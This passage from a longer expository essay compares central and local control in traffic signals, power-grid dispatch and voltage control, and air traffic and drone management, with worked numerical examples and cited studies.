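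The coordinated plan was also a weak baseline in the runs without pedestrians. It did better with pedestrian periods than without them, because the longer greens on the side streets lasted until platoons arrived. An engineer could have used those longer greens even with no pedestrians. Compared with that plan, the local rule saves 20 percent instead of 38 percent with the planned traffic, and 34 percent instead of 56 percent with the changed traffic. Day and Bullock included a pedestrian period in every green to show the largest effect pedestrians could have, so most real streets would fall between that case and the one with no pedestrians.

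### When a whole district fills up

Local rules have a more serious weakness when traffic is very heavy. As more cars enter a district, the flow of traffic through it rises, peaks at a critical density, and then falls because queues reach back into intersections and block cars going elsewhere. In 2008, Geroliminis and Daganzo reported this curve, which engineers call the network fundamental diagram, in data from Yokohama. Beyond the peak, every extra car makes it harder for the others to leave, and the district can lock up.

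Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis (2022), in *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks*, give two reasons why max pressure may fail at this point. First, an intersection without readings from farther away reacts late to a fast-building jam. Second, once all the queues around it are full, the differences between them disappear. For example, if every road holds 20 cars, every weight is zero and the rule has no basis for choosing. Holding cars back outside the district would help, but an ordinary local rule doesn't account for how full the district is.

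Perimeter control, also called gating, does this centrally. A controller measures the average density in the district and shortens the greens that let cars in when the density gets too high. Elouni, Abdelghaffar and Rakha (2021), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, used the formula

$$q_n = q_{n-1} + K_P\,(e_n - e_{n-1}) + K_I\,e_n$$

where $q_n$ is the number of cars per hour to let in and $e_n$ is the critical density minus the measured density. In their simulated district, the critical density was 48 cars per kilometer and the usual inflow was 4,340 cars an hour, with $K_P$ = 631 and $K_I$ = 176. If density rises from 48 to 50, $e$ goes from 0 to −2 and the controller cuts the inflow by 2 × 631 + 2 × 176 = 1,614, to 2,726 cars an hour. If density is still 50 at the next reading, it cuts another 352.

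Gating makes cars queue outside the district, and those queues can block other streets. The critical density is a reliable guide only if congestion is spread fairly evenly, which is rare in city centers. Gating also does little when a few streets are jammed but the district as a whole has room.

Elouni and colleagues simulated 36 signals in a grid modeled on downtown Washington, D.C. They tested a fixed timing plan, a central controller that adjusted green splits and a local controller that adjusted splits and cycle lengths, each with and without gating. Gating improved all three, cutting the average trip under the fixed plan from 707 seconds to 593. A fourth controller, which they had helped to develop, achieved an average trip of 412 seconds without gating, compared with 526 for the best gated design. Under the fourth controller, the district never exceeded its critical density.

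This controller is a local rule that treats the phases at an intersection as players in a bargaining game. It picks the action that maximizes the product of the phases' spare queue space. If two phases each have room for 20 cars, an action that leaves queues of 4 and 16 scores 16 × 4 = 64, and one that leaves two queues of 10 scores 10 × 10 = 100. The rule therefore favors balanced queues that are less likely to spill back.

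The result shows that a good local rule can sometimes keep a district from filling up. It is weaker evidence about central control in general, because faster reactions may explain much of the difference. The new local controller made a decision every 10 seconds and could serve the phases in any order, while the central one updated its splits every 60 seconds and the other local one every 240 seconds.

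Tsitsokas and colleagues simulated a real city network with more than 900 intersections and found that a hybrid of gating and max pressure did better than either alone, in both moderate and heavy congestion. Liu and Gayah built gating into the local rule. When a district is too dense, each signal at its edge subtracts a penalty from the weight of movements into the district. Those signals need only one extra number, the district's average density, and the guarantee of stable queues still holds as long as the penalty has an upper limit.

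### Fewer signals can work better

A city does not have to convert every signal to max pressure. Al Asif and colleagues describe a simulation of a real network with 33 signals in which using a version of max pressure at every intersection cut total travel time by 8.2 percent. A search program then tried max pressure at different sets of intersections and left the others on fixed timing. Converting eight well-chosen signals cut travel time by 10.39 percent, and the best result was an 11.35 percent cut with 20 signals. The best intersections to convert were not always those with the longest delays or queues.

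In a 2021 simulation by Tsitsokas and colleagues, converting a quarter of the intersections, chosen for their heavy and uneven queues, gave more than 85 percent of the benefit of converting all of them. In their later study, converting a chosen subset worked as well as converting the full network, or better. A signal that responds well to its own queues can send cars to the next intersection at a bad time, so adding more such signals does not necessarily help. Some of the advantage in the 33-signal study may come from the search itself, because a program that keeps the best of many simulated layouts tends to pick one that suits the simulated traffic unusually well. In both cases, someone with a view of the whole network chose the sites once, in advance, and the signals then ran by themselves.

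### Results from real streets

Mercader, Uwayid and Haddad, in *Max-pressure traffic controller based on travel times*, used travel times instead of queue lengths, which are harder to estimate. In their trial at an intersection in Jerusalem, the controller cut travel time by about 4 percent compared with fixed timing. Zoabi and Haddad, in *An experimental study on Max-Pressure traffic controller based on travel time delays*, tested a related controller at a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, and found shorter queues than with the existing signals, which already responded to sensors.

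The widest trial, reported in *A simple crowdsourced delay-based traffic signal control* (Dixit, Nair and colleagues, 2020), covered seven intersections in Thane and Noida, India, and Bandung, Indonesia. A controller that cost about 35 dollars received delays from Google Maps every five minutes. It kept the existing cycle and order of phases but divided the green time in proportion to delay, so an approach with half of the total delay got half of the available green. At each intersection, the approach that improved most had 12 to 30 percent less delay, but some minor approaches got slower. The new system ran for only one day at one intersection and two days at three others. The rule was a simpler relative of max pressure that ignored downstream queues, so the trial did not test the max pressure theorem.

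Better planning can also help without any live control. In Birmingham, Michigan, researchers used location data from General Motors cars, which make up 6 to 10 percent of American traffic, to retime 34 signals, most of them on fixed plans. The University of Michigan's *Improving traffic signal timing with a handful of connected vehicles* reports 20 to 30 percent fewer stops. Adaptive signals can cost up to 50,000 dollars per intersection, and retiming costs far less. Most towns retime their signals only every two to five years, and some wait decades, so part of the gain came from replacing an old plan. A drop in stops is not the same as a drop in travel time, and a city can't tell from either the 4 percent in Jerusalem or the 20 to 30 percent in Birmingham which kind of control to buy.

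### Learned controllers and the conflict monitor

Many researchers now train signal controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and learns which ones earn the most reward. One such controller, PressLight, uses pressure in its reward, and its successor, MPLight, extends the method to large networks by sharing what it learns among the signals. Varaiya's guarantee does not cover these controllers, because his proof requires the signal to choose the phase with the highest pressure every time, and a trained program may choose another. The program may do better on average in the traffic it trained on, but its queues might grow without end under some patterns of demand.

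Some designs let a program learn only part of the job. In one, max pressure sets the order of the phases and the program learns how long each should last. In another, by Zhu and Tan (2026), the program learns how to combine several measures of pressure, but the max pressure rule still chooses the phase, and the guarantee of stable queues still holds. Wang and colleagues trained a program to tune when their controller switches phases. In simulation, total delay was about 44 percent lower than with an untuned rule, but they did not prove that the tuned version keeps queues stable.

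New signal software has to work through the equipment in the roadside cabinet. The University of Minnesota's *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing* describes how researchers connected a max pressure program to the physical controllers that Hennepin County uses and had them run a simulated copy of a real intersection. The program chose the timing and the controller switched the lights. The tests succeeded, and the team plans more cabinet tests with pedestrian calls and emergency vehicles, then a trial on a street with three to five signals.

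The cabinet also holds a separate safety device called a conflict monitor. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps to detect which are lit, and checks them against a list of movements that can safely have green together. Technicians set this list for each intersection, and the program that chooses the timing cannot change it. If crossing streams get green at the same time for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the signals flashing until a technician resets the monitor. It does this whether the command came from a central computer, a local rule or a trained program.

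## What does central dispatch save in a power grid?

Power grids offer better evidence on central control than city streets do. Since the late 1990s, many American regions have handed the choice of which power plants run to a larger center, on known dates, while other regions did not. Studies of these changes estimate that they cut the cost of running the plants by roughly 4 to 5 percent. Control centers already balanced the grid in every region before the change, so the saving comes from making the center larger or more detailed.

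### Three layers of control

Choosing how much each plant should produce is called dispatch, and it is the slowest of three layers of control. The fastest layer is the governors, which act within seconds by a local rule called droop. With a common American setting, a drop of 5 percent in frequency, or 3 hertz, would take a generator from zero to full output, and smaller drops have a proportional effect:

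$$P = P_{set} + \frac{60 - F}{3}\,P_{max}$$

Here $P$ is the generator's output, $P_{set}$ its setpoint, $P_{max}$ its capacity and $F$ the frequency. (Real governors also ignore very small deviations.)

Suppose generators with a combined capacity of 10,000 megawatts are running with room to spare, and another plant that was producing 200 megawatts drops out. Frequency falls until the governors have added 200 megawatts. That is 2 percent of their capacity, so frequency settles 2 percent of 3 hertz below normal, at 59.94 hertz. A 1,000-megawatt generator has then added 20 megawatts and a 100-megawatt generator has added 2. The generators can share the work without exchanging messages because frequency is practically the same all over a grid, so each governor's own reading shows how far short the whole grid is.

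Droop always leaves a small gap like this one, since governors add power only while frequency is low. If each governor instead tried to hold exactly 60 hertz, two with slightly different meters would work against each other, one raising output while the other cut it.

Automatic generation control, run from the control center, closes the gap within minutes. It adds up the area control error over time and changes $P_{set}$ at selected generators until the error is zero. In the example, it would raise the setpoints by a total of 200 megawatts. As frequency returns to 60 hertz, the last term of the formula falls to zero and the governors are ready for the next loss.

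Economic dispatch calculates the cheapest way to divide the load among power plants. In American wholesale markets, a computer repeats this calculation every five minutes and sends out new setpoints. If the calculation stopped for an hour, plants could hold their last setpoints while the two faster layers kept supply and demand in balance, and the main effect at first would be higher costs.

### The cheapest split between two plants

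Suppose a coal plant and a gas plant must together supply 300 megawatts. Producing one more megawatt-hour costs 10 + 0.1$P$ dollars at the coal plant and 20 + 0.1$P$ dollars at the gas plant, where $P$ is the plant's output in megawatts. This is the plant's marginal cost. Whenever the two marginal costs differ, shifting a little output to the cheaper plant saves money, so the best split makes them equal:

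$$10 + 0.1\,P_{coal} = 20 + 0.1\,P_{gas}, \qquad P_{coal} + P_{gas} = 300$$

The cheapest split is 200 megawatts of coal power and 100 of gas power, with both marginal costs at 30 dollars per megawatt-hour. Coal then costs 10 × 200 + 0.05 × 200² = 4,000 dollars an hour and gas costs 20 × 100 + 0.05 × 100² = 2,500, for a total of 6,500. If each plant produced 150 megawatts, the total would be 2,625 + 4,125 = 6,750. The cheapest split therefore saves 250 dollars an hour, or 3.7 percent, compared with the equal split.

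Small mistakes cost very little. If both plants are $d$ megawatts away from the best split, the extra cost is $0.1d^2$ dollars an hour, or 10 dollars for a 10-megawatt mistake and 250 dollars for a 50-megawatt one. The center can therefore work with data a few minutes old, as long as faster controls keep the grid in balance.

The center could announce a price of 30 dollars per megawatt-hour instead of giving each plant its own target. Each owner would raise output until one more megawatt-hour cost 30 dollars to produce. The coal plant would stop at 200 megawatts and the gas plant at 100, although neither owner knew the other's costs. Hayek described prices coordinating people's decisions in this way.

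Someone still has to find the right price. Suppose the center needs 300 megawatts and starts at 25 dollars, at which the plants offer 150 and 50 megawatts. It then raises the price by 4 cents for each missing megawatt. The next price is 29 dollars, which brings 280 megawatts, followed by 29.80, which brings 296, and 29.96, which brings 299.2. With a step of 12 cents per megawatt, the price would alternate between too high and too low, with a larger error each time. Operators cannot search like this with live plants, because supply has to match demand throughout. Owners submit bids that state the price at which they would supply each amount, and the operator's computer finds the solution before any plant changes its output.

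### Where a single price fails

Plants also have costs that don't depend on how much they produce. Suppose the gas plant burns 600 dollars of fuel an hour just to stay on. Using both plants is still cheapest, at 7,100 dollars an hour, because the coal plant alone would cost 7,500. But at a price of 30 dollars, the gas plant's owner would earn 3,000 dollars and spend 3,100, and so would shut it down. No other price matches supply to demand either. Below about 31 dollars, the gas plant stays off and the coal plant offers less than 210 megawatts. Above that, the gas plant comes on and the two together offer more than 319. The operator therefore has to decide directly which plants run, which is called unit commitment, and then pay the gas plant's owner the missing 100 dollars.

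Limits on power lines cause a different problem, because nobody can choose the path that power takes. *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Mansur and White, 2008) illustrates this with three plants at the corners of a triangle. A unit of power costs 5 dollars to make at A, 15 at B and 16 at C, and customers at B need 900 units. The line between A and C can carry 100 units, and the other two lines can carry 500 each. When A sends power to B, two thirds of it goes directly and one third goes through C, because that route is twice as long. A can therefore send only 300 units before the line to C is full. Each of these units costs 10 dollars less than one made at B, so the total saving is 3,000 dollars.

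Now C, the most expensive plant, also sends 300 units to B. A third of this power travels through A and cancels flow in the other direction on the line between A and C, so A can send 300 more units. The total saving is now 600 × 10 − 300 × 1 = 5,700 dollars. A buyer at B who looked only at prices would not have bought from C.

In a triangle, the buyer could work this out, but real networks have around 10,000 points where power enters or leaves, and each firm keeps its output and costs private. Before central markets, pairs of firms made private deals and reserved space on the lines in order of arrival. Mansur and White show what this can cost on a line that carries 80 units. A deal for 80 units, worth 2 dollars a unit, sends 75 percent of its power over the line, so it uses 60 units of the line's capacity. A later deal for 1,200 units, worth 10 dollars a unit, sends only 5 percent over the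 line, so it also needs 60. Only 20 are left, so the later deal shrinks to 400 units, and together the deals are worth 4,160 dollars. If the larger deal had come first, they would have been worth 12,053 dollars. A central calculation uses all the offers at once, so the order of arrival doesn't matter, and it can set a separate price at each point.

### What happened when regions switched

On October 1, 2004, nineteen Midwestern firms that had traded only through private deals joined PJM, which runs a central power auction in the eastern United States. The firms, plants and lines stayed the same, so Mansur and White could isolate the effect of the new rules. The net flow of power from the Midwest to the east rose from 35 million to 105 million kilowatt-hours a day. The gap between Midwestern and eastern prices shrank by 35 to 49 percent in peak hours and by 37 to 81 percent at night. Of the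 new members' 66 generating units in the data, the six largest produced 22 percent more off-peak power than in the six months before the firms joined. A year earlier, their off-peak output had barely changed between the same months.

Mansur and White estimated the gain at $162 million to $181 million a year, compared with a one-time cost of about $40 million. Private trading had captured about 45 percent of the gains from trade that the auction later produced. Fuel prices rose that winter, but by similar amounts in both regions, and price gaps had not narrowed in the fall of the previous year. The dollar figures are less certain than the change in flows, because they depend on a model of how much power the firms would have traded without the auction.

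The economist Steve Cicala studied a wider change, in which 60 areas switched from dispatch by local utilities to central auctions between 1999 and 2012. Each area switched overnight, but on different dates. The auctions' share of American generating capacity rose from 10 percent to about 60 percent. Cicala compared how operating costs changed in areas that switched with how they changed over the same period in areas that did not. According to *Market failures vs. regulatory shortcomings* (2022), a summary by the American Economic Association, the cost of running uneconomical plants fell by 16 percent and the gains from trade between areas rose by 55 percent. Together these saved 3 to 5 billion dollars a year, or about 5 percent of the variable cost of generation in the market areas.

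The staggered dates strengthen this evidence, since local events are unlikely to favor the switching areas repeatedly. Trade between areas still weakens the evidence, because a switch in one area can also change costs in the areas used for comparison.

Cicala describes the reform as a move from central planning to markets, but it also centralized dispatch. Each utility's engineers had run a small dispatch center and knew their own plants well. The auctions replaced many of these centers with a few large ones, whose operators got information about the plants from the owners' bids. The gain came from using that information to optimize over a larger area.

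In December 2010, the Texas electricity market switched from setting prices for a few large zones to setting them for individual points on the network, which let the central calculation account for line limits more exactly. *Quantifying the Benefits of Nodal Market Design in the Texas Electricity Market* estimates that the change cut the daily variable cost of thermal generation by 3.9 percent for the same output.

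Forecasts made before regions join a market are usually lower. The Brattle Group (2016), a consultancy, reviewed such studies and found that most predicted savings of 1 to 3 percent. It notes that the simulations typically leave out abnormal conditions, such as extreme weather or the loss of several plants, when power from a neighbor may be worth far more than usual.

### The western market's own figures

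In much of the American West, utilities still balance their own areas but also take part in a shared real-time market, which moves power between them every few minutes. At the start of 2026, the market covered 22 balancing authorities in 11 states. The California ISO, which runs California's grid, also operates this market and calculates its benefits. Its latest figures, from *Cost savings for participants in both markets continue to grow* (October 29, 2026), show savings of 520 million dollars in the third quarter and 9.6 billion since the market opened in 2014. A newer market, in which utilities also plan a day ahead together, saved 32.77 million dollars in its first five months.

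Nobody can observe what the West would have spent without the real-time market, so the operator estimates it. According to Western EIM's *EIM Quarterly Benefit Report Methodology* (2026), the operator compares the actual cost in each five-minute interval with the cost of a hypothetical dispatch in which each area meets the same imbalance from its own plants. It treats plant owners' bids as their costs and approximates the cost of starting plants in California.

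One example in the document shows how much the estimated benefit depends on what the area is assumed to have done without the market. In PacifiCorp's eastern area, demand is 10 megawatts above schedule, and a crowded line forces plants that run at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour to cut their output by 100 megawatts. The area imports 110 megawatts at 120 dollars per megawatt-hour instead. A simple calculation gives the market a benefit of minus 11,000 dollars, because it assumes that without the market the area would have run its cheap plants as if the line had room. The operator corrects for this by adding the 10,000 dollars that the area would have spent anyway to relieve the line, and by assuming that the other 10 megawatts would have come from plants at 125 dollars per megawatt-hour. The benefit becomes plus 50 dollars.

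The correction is sensible, since the line would have been crowded with or without the market. Ignoring line limits in the imagined dispatch generally makes the benefit look too small. Assuming that the imagined utilities make no new trades with their neighbors within the hour makes it look too large, since real utilities would probably make a few. The 9.6 billion dollars is therefore an estimate, made by an organization with an interest in the result, and it deserves less weight than Cicala's comparison of actual costs. In August 2026, staff at California's utility regulator also asked the operator to publish the method behind discrepancies in its data on the day-ahead market (DiGangi, 2026, *CAISO’s load-balancing EDAM math doesn’t add up, says CPUC staff*). Their request did not concern the real-time savings.

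### False bids

A central optimizer that relies on bids can do worse than a crude rule if the bids are false. In the two-plant example, ignoring the gas plant's fixed cost, suppose the coal plant's owner offers only 140 megawatts. The gas plant must supply the other 160, and the price rises to 36 dollars, its marginal cost at that output. The coal plant sells less but earns more on each unit, so its hourly profit rises from 2,000 to 2,660 dollars. Production cost rises from 6,500 to 6,860 dollars, more than if the two plants split the output equally. Customers pay 10,800 dollars instead of 9,000.

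Economists call this ability to raise prices "market power". In a study of the PJM market, Mansur found that actual production costs were 3 to 8 percent above competitive levels. As in the example, the firms with market power cut their output, and costs rose at the smaller firms that made up the difference. A loss of this size could cancel much of the gain from central dispatch, but Cicala's 5 percent already allows for it because he compared actual generation costs. His figure is a weaker guide to customers' bills, which in the example rise by 20 percent while costs rise by less than 6 percent.

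Markets therefore employ monitors who check bids against costs. PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, judged the energy market's 2025 results competitive in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). It judged the results of the capacity market, which pays plants to be available in future years, not competitive for three delivery years in a row.

A larger market can limit market power by bringing in more competitors, but some firms lose from that. Hausman, an economist at the University of Michigan, calculated that four firms would together have lost 1.6 billion dollars of net revenue in 2022 if the market she studied had been fully integrated. Such firms may be able to block the new power lines that integration needs, which would prevent the savings from central dispatch over a larger area.

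### Reaching the central answer without a center

Regions can also find the cheapest plan by negotiating with their neighbors, without sharing their costs. Engineers call this distributed optimal power flow and often solve it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM).

Suppose the coal plant and the gas plant, again without the fixed cost, are in different regions, each with 150 megawatts of demand, and a line joins the two. The best plan sends 50 megawatts from the coal region to the gas region. In each round, both regions propose a flow $f$ that minimizes

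$$C(f) \mp \lambda f + \frac{\rho}{2}(f - z)^2$$

Here $C(f)$ is the region's own production cost if that flow takes place, $\lambda$ is the current price, and $z$ is the average of the two proposals from the last round. The sign before $\lambda f$ is minus for the seller and plus for the buyer. The last term penalizes departures from $z$, with a strength set by $\rho$, to keep the proposals from swinging wildly. After each round, the price rises by $\rho/2$ for every megawatt by which the buyer's request exceeds the seller's offer.

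The price starts at 25 dollars and the average at zero, with $\rho$ = 0.1. In the first round, the coal region offers nothing and the gas region asks for 50 megawatts, so the average becomes 25 and the price 27.50. In the second, the coal region offers 25 and the gas region still asks for 50, so the average becomes 37.5 and the price 28.75. After five rounds the average is 48.4 megawatts, and a plan with that flow costs 24 cents an hour more than the central optimum of 6,500 dollars an hour.

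ADMM always approaches the central answer if the problem is convex, which means that any mix of two workable plans is also workable and costs no more than the same mix of their costs. Start-up decisions aren't convex, since a plant is either on or off, and neither are the exact equations for alternating current. On such problems the regions may settle on a worse plan or fail to agree. These problems are hard for a central computer too, but it has all the data and can compare complete plans. ADMM can also need many rounds of messages on large networks. It keeps costs private and doesn't need a central computer, but a region can still exercise market power by negotiating as if its costs were higher than they are.

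### Why voltage control needs messages

Many small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, connect to local lines that have no communication network. *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks* (2013) gives this as the reason to look for purely local control. Inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, can help keep voltage within limits by injecting or absorbing reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it raises or lowers the voltage along a line. Governors work without exchanging messages, so inverters might be able to as well.

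Inverters that respond only to their own meters cannot always keep voltage within limits, because voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place. Suppose a line must stay between 207 and 253 volts, with one inverter near the substation and another at the far end. On a sunny afternoon the far end is at 255 volts, even with its own inverter absorbing all it can. On a winter evening it is at 205 volts, with its inverter injecting all it can. The near inverter can move the voltage along the whole line by 2 volts in either direction, which is just enough in both cases. But it must absorb in the afternoon and inject in the evening, and its own meter reads 230 volts both times, so no rule that uses only that reading can be right in both cases. A one-bit message from the far inverter, meaning "too high" or "too low", would solve the problem.

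Bolognani and colleagues gave a general proof that purely local voltage control can fail even when a solution exists. In *Fully Distributed Peer-to-Peer Optimal Voltage Control with Minimal Model Requirements*, Ortmann, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) add that local rules can make matters worse. They also show that no central controller is needed if controllers exchange messages with their neighbors and know the electrical distance to them. Their controller worked on a real 400-volt line, even though the messages were not synchronized.

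The messages can be very short. *Voltage Control Using Limited Communication* (Magnússon, Qu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method in which neighbors exchange only a few bits at each step, and gives the number of bits needed for a given accuracy. Where even that is impossible, engineers can settle for a weaker goal. *Voltage Regulation Algorithms for Multiphase Power Distribution Grids* (2015) describes rules that work without communication once the goal is lowered from holding the voltage within limits to discouraging large deviations.

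## Who should decide which flights wait and which turn?

In air traffic, as in a power grid, who decides depends on how soon the decision must take effect. Flow managers decide hours ahead which flights will wait on the ground. In the United States and Europe, a center assigns these delays, and airlines then rearrange some of them among their own flights. Controllers make decisions about separation, such as which aircraft must turn to avoid another, minutes ahead. In the last half minute or so before a possible collision, instructions from an onboard device take precedence over the controllers' instructions.

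### Six flights and six landing slots

In fog, an airport that usually lands a plane every five minutes may manage only one every ten. In a ground delay program, the Command Center then lowers the planned landing rate for some hours and times each take-off to match a landing slot. According to *Collaborative Virtual Queue* (2008), planners start a program as soon as they think arrivals will very probably exceed capacity. Flights three hours away are therefore held on the ground before anyone knows what the weather will be when they land. If the fog lifts sooner than forecast, distant flights that are still on the ground cannot arrive in time to use the extra landing slots.

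Suppose six flights from three airlines are due five minutes apart, and the airport has one landing slot every ten minutes. Under the American method, ration-by-schedule, flights get slots in the order they were originally due. The last two columns of the table show what happens if airline B then cancels its 9:10 flight.

| Due | Airline | Slot | Delay (min) | Slot after B cancels | Delay (min) |
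|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | 9:00 | 0 | 9:00 | 0 |
| 9:05 | A | 9:10 | 5 | 9:10 | 5 |
| 9:10 | B | 9:20 | 10 | canceled | – |
| 9:15 | C | 9:30 | 15 | 9:20 | 5 |
| 9:20 | C | 9:40 | 20 | 9:40 | 20 |
| 9:25 | B | 9:50 | 25 | 9:30 | 5 |
| Total | | | 75 | | 35 |

The slots fall 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes after nine, which adds up to 150 minutes. The flights' due times add up to 75 minutes, so the total delay is 75 minutes. As long as every slot goes to a flight that can arrive in time to use it, the assignment changes only which airlines bear the delay.

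Ration-by-schedule settles that argument with a rule that is hard to manipulate. Under the earlier American method, the Command Center assigned slots based on the airlines' latest estimates, so an airline that reported a late or canceled flight could lose its place. Airlines therefore had a reason not to report these changes, and slots went unused. Slots now depend on the original schedule, and a second step, called compression, rewards an airline for giving one up. When B cancels its 9:10 flight, its other flight cannot use the 9:20 slot because it is not due until 9:25. The program moves C's 9:15 flight into the 9:20 slot and gives B the 9:30 slot that C's flight had. B's remaining flight now waits 5 minutes instead of 25, and no flight waits longer than before.

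Airlines can also exchange slots between their own flights. If C's 9:20 flight carries passengers with a tight connection, C can give it the 9:30 slot and move the 9:15 flight to 9:40. The two flights still wait 35 minutes in total, but the connecting passengers land ten minutes sooner. Such exchanges are part of collaborative decision making, an American program from the 1990s in which airlines and the Command Center share schedules and see the same demand forecast. Airlines can see how many flights are due and ask for particular slots, but they get no information about their competitors. In Europe, the Network Manager first assigns slots by a similar rule, "first planned, first served", according to *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (2025). An airline can then ask the Network Manager to swap slots between its own flights.

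Hayek's argument about local knowledge explains much of this arrangement. Only the airline knows which passengers have connections and which crew is close to its legal limit on working hours. If a center asked how urgent each flight was, airlines would have as much reason to exaggerate as drivers. When an airline exchanges its own slots, exaggerating one flight's urgency delays another of its own flights. The benefit depends on the airline knowing where its crews and aircraft are, which Southwest lost track of in December 2022.

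### What an optimizer could save, and what fairness costs

A minute of delay costs more for some flights than for others. Suppose B's 9:25 flight is a large jet whose delay costs 100 dollars a minute, and each other flight's delay costs 20 dollars a minute. Ration-by-schedule then costs 50 × 20 + 25 × 100 = 3,500 dollars. The cheapest plan puts the jet in the 9:30 slot and moves both of C's flights behind it, which costs 70 × 20 + 5 × 100 = 1,900 dollars. The fair plan costs 1,600 dollars more than the cheapest one, and this difference is called the price of fairness.

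B cannot get this saving by swapping its own slots, because its other slot is at 9:20, before the jet can arrive. C would have to give way, which would cost it 400 dollars, so it would have no reason to agree unless B paid it. A central optimizer could impose the change, but it would have to rely on B's own estimate of what the jet's delay costs.

In *Delay Mitigation in Air Traffic Flow Management*, Makhtoumi (2020) objects that ration-by-schedule treats every flight's slot as the same length. A small plane must stay farther back when it follows a large one, because of the turbulence in the large plane's wake. Alternating large and small planes therefore takes longer than grouping them by size, so the total delay depends on the order of the flights.

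A center can also save minutes when flights pass through more than one bottleneck. Suppose flights X and Y both want to enter a crowded sector of airspace at 9:00, and the sector can admit one flight every ten minutes. X was scheduled first, but fog at its destination will delay it by ten minutes anyway. If X enters first, Y waits ten minutes for the sector and X waits ten minutes at its destination, for a total of 20. If Y enters first, Y has no delay and X spends its unavoidable ten minutes waiting for the sector, for a total of 10. Two separate programs that each serve the earliest flight first would miss this saving.

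Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson published a model in 1998 that plans such a network as a whole. It chooses how long each flight waits on the ground and in the air so as to minimize

$$\sum_f \left(c_g\,g_f + c_a\,a_f\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_f \left(w_{f,t} - w_{f,t-1}\right) \le A_t$$

Here $g_f$ and $a_f$ are the ground and airborne delay of flight $f$, and $c_g$ and $c_a$ are their costs per minute. Since $c_a$ is larger, the solution tends to delay planes on the ground rather than in the air. $A_t$ is the number of planes that can land in period $t$, and $w_{f,t}$ is 1 if flight $f$ has landed by period $t$ and 0 otherwise. For a flight that lands in the fourth of five periods, $w$ is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the difference between each value and the one before it is 1 only in the fourth period. Similar limits apply to departures and to every sector of airspace.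 The problem is much easier to solve when $w$ records whether a flight has landed by a period instead of in it, and the researchers handled cases with several thousand flights. *An Integer Optimization Approach to Large-Scale Air Traffic Flow Management* (Bertsimas, Lulli and Odoni, 2011) extended the approach to speed changes and new routes.

The estimated savings are modest. Cynthia Barnhart, Bertsimas and two colleagues calculated in 2012 that better coordination between American flow programs, with a penalty for unfairness included, could save 25 to 50 million dollars a year, while delays cost American airlines billions. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization of Multi-Objective Runway* (2025) describes work by Soomer and Koole on landing order, in which fairer schedules still cost considerably less than landing flights first come, first served. Soomer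 and Koole had to test several definitions of fairness because airlines do not agree on one.

*Central Authority–Controlled Air Traffic Flow Management* presents a model in which one authority makes every decision, including which flights take another route or land at a different airport. In current practice, people make more of the decisions. In Europe, local staff watch demand and propose a limit on traffic, the Network Manager agrees to it, and then a program assigns the slots. *A Sequential Planning Framework* reports that planners revise these limits often, so the day's plan needs constant oversight and is hard for airlines to predict. A stronger optimizer might reduce the number of revisions, or increase it by recalculating with every new forecast. It would also need complete flight plans, and in August 2023 a failure in Britain's flight-plan system disrupted travel across Europe.

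### Letting aircraft keep their own distance

Keeping aircraft apart seems to suit local rules better, since two aircraft on converging paths can each detect the other. In the 1990s American airlines and regulators promoted free flight, in which crews would choose their own routes and keep their own distance. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR tested the idea with airline crews in simulators. A program on each aircraft predicted how close it would come to the other and suggested a move away from the other's predicted position. Because both programs used the same prediction, they suggested moves in opposite directions, so the crews did not have to negotiate. Crews coped with up to three times the traffic density of Western Europe at the time.

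These trials covered cruising flight, where planes have plenty of room. Near a busy airport, many planes want the same runway, and a rule for keeping planes apart doesn't determine which one lands first. Controllers still separate most airliners.

Drones raise the question again, because controllers could not talk to thousands of them over one city. *Metropolis II*, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, used simulation to compare three competing systems for drone deliveries over Vienna, each designed by a different team in a European project of the same name. The central system planned every flight before take-off so that no two would meet, using 16 altitude layers and short departure delays. After take-off, the drones followed their plans and did not react to one another. In the decentralized system, drones took off without a coordinated plan and avoided each other by changing speed or altitude,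 although a central program still warned them about crowded streets. The hybrid system combined central planning with avoidance in flight.

The drones were supposed to stay at least 32 meters apart horizontally or 25 feet apart vertically. The researchers counted a conflict when two drones were on course to break this limit within ten seconds, and an intrusion when they did break it. At high traffic levels, the decentralized system had about ten times as many conflicts as the central one but a similar number of intrusions. Almost all of its conflicts ended without an intrusion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the central system had 1,000 conflicts and avoided an intrusion in 60 percent of them, it would have 400 intrusions. If the decentralized system had 10,000 conflicts and avoided an intrusion in 95 percent of them, it would have 500.

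Badea, Morfin and colleagues (2022), in *D3.2 Concept Trade-off Report*, give the details. Over the city's streets, where drones had to fly between buildings in all three systems, the expected number of intrusions in any 30 seconds was

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,p$$

where $N$ is the number of drones in the area and $p$ is the chance that a given pair comes too close. The first factor counts the pairs, so twice as many drones produce about four times as many intrusions. The second row of the table applies their estimates of $p$ to 400 drones.

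| | Central | Hybrid | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that did not become intrusions | about 60% | about 90% | over 95% |
| Intrusions per 30 seconds among 400 drones over streets | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Flights longer than the 30-minute battery life | 1.5% | 18% | 2% |

The hybrid was the safest system by this measure, with roughly 30 percent fewer intrusions than the central one. Its advantage was larger across the whole city, but its designers had also routed traffic around the center on ring routes, where neighboring drones flew in the same direction at the same speed. Part of the hybrid's safety therefore came from its route layout rather than from who made the decisions. The detours also lengthened flights. Even in light traffic, hybrid flights arrived about ten minutes later than on an ideal route. When the researchers removed the planner's preference for detours, delays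 fell but stayed above those of the other two systems. They tested this only at the two lowest traffic levels, with three runs at each.

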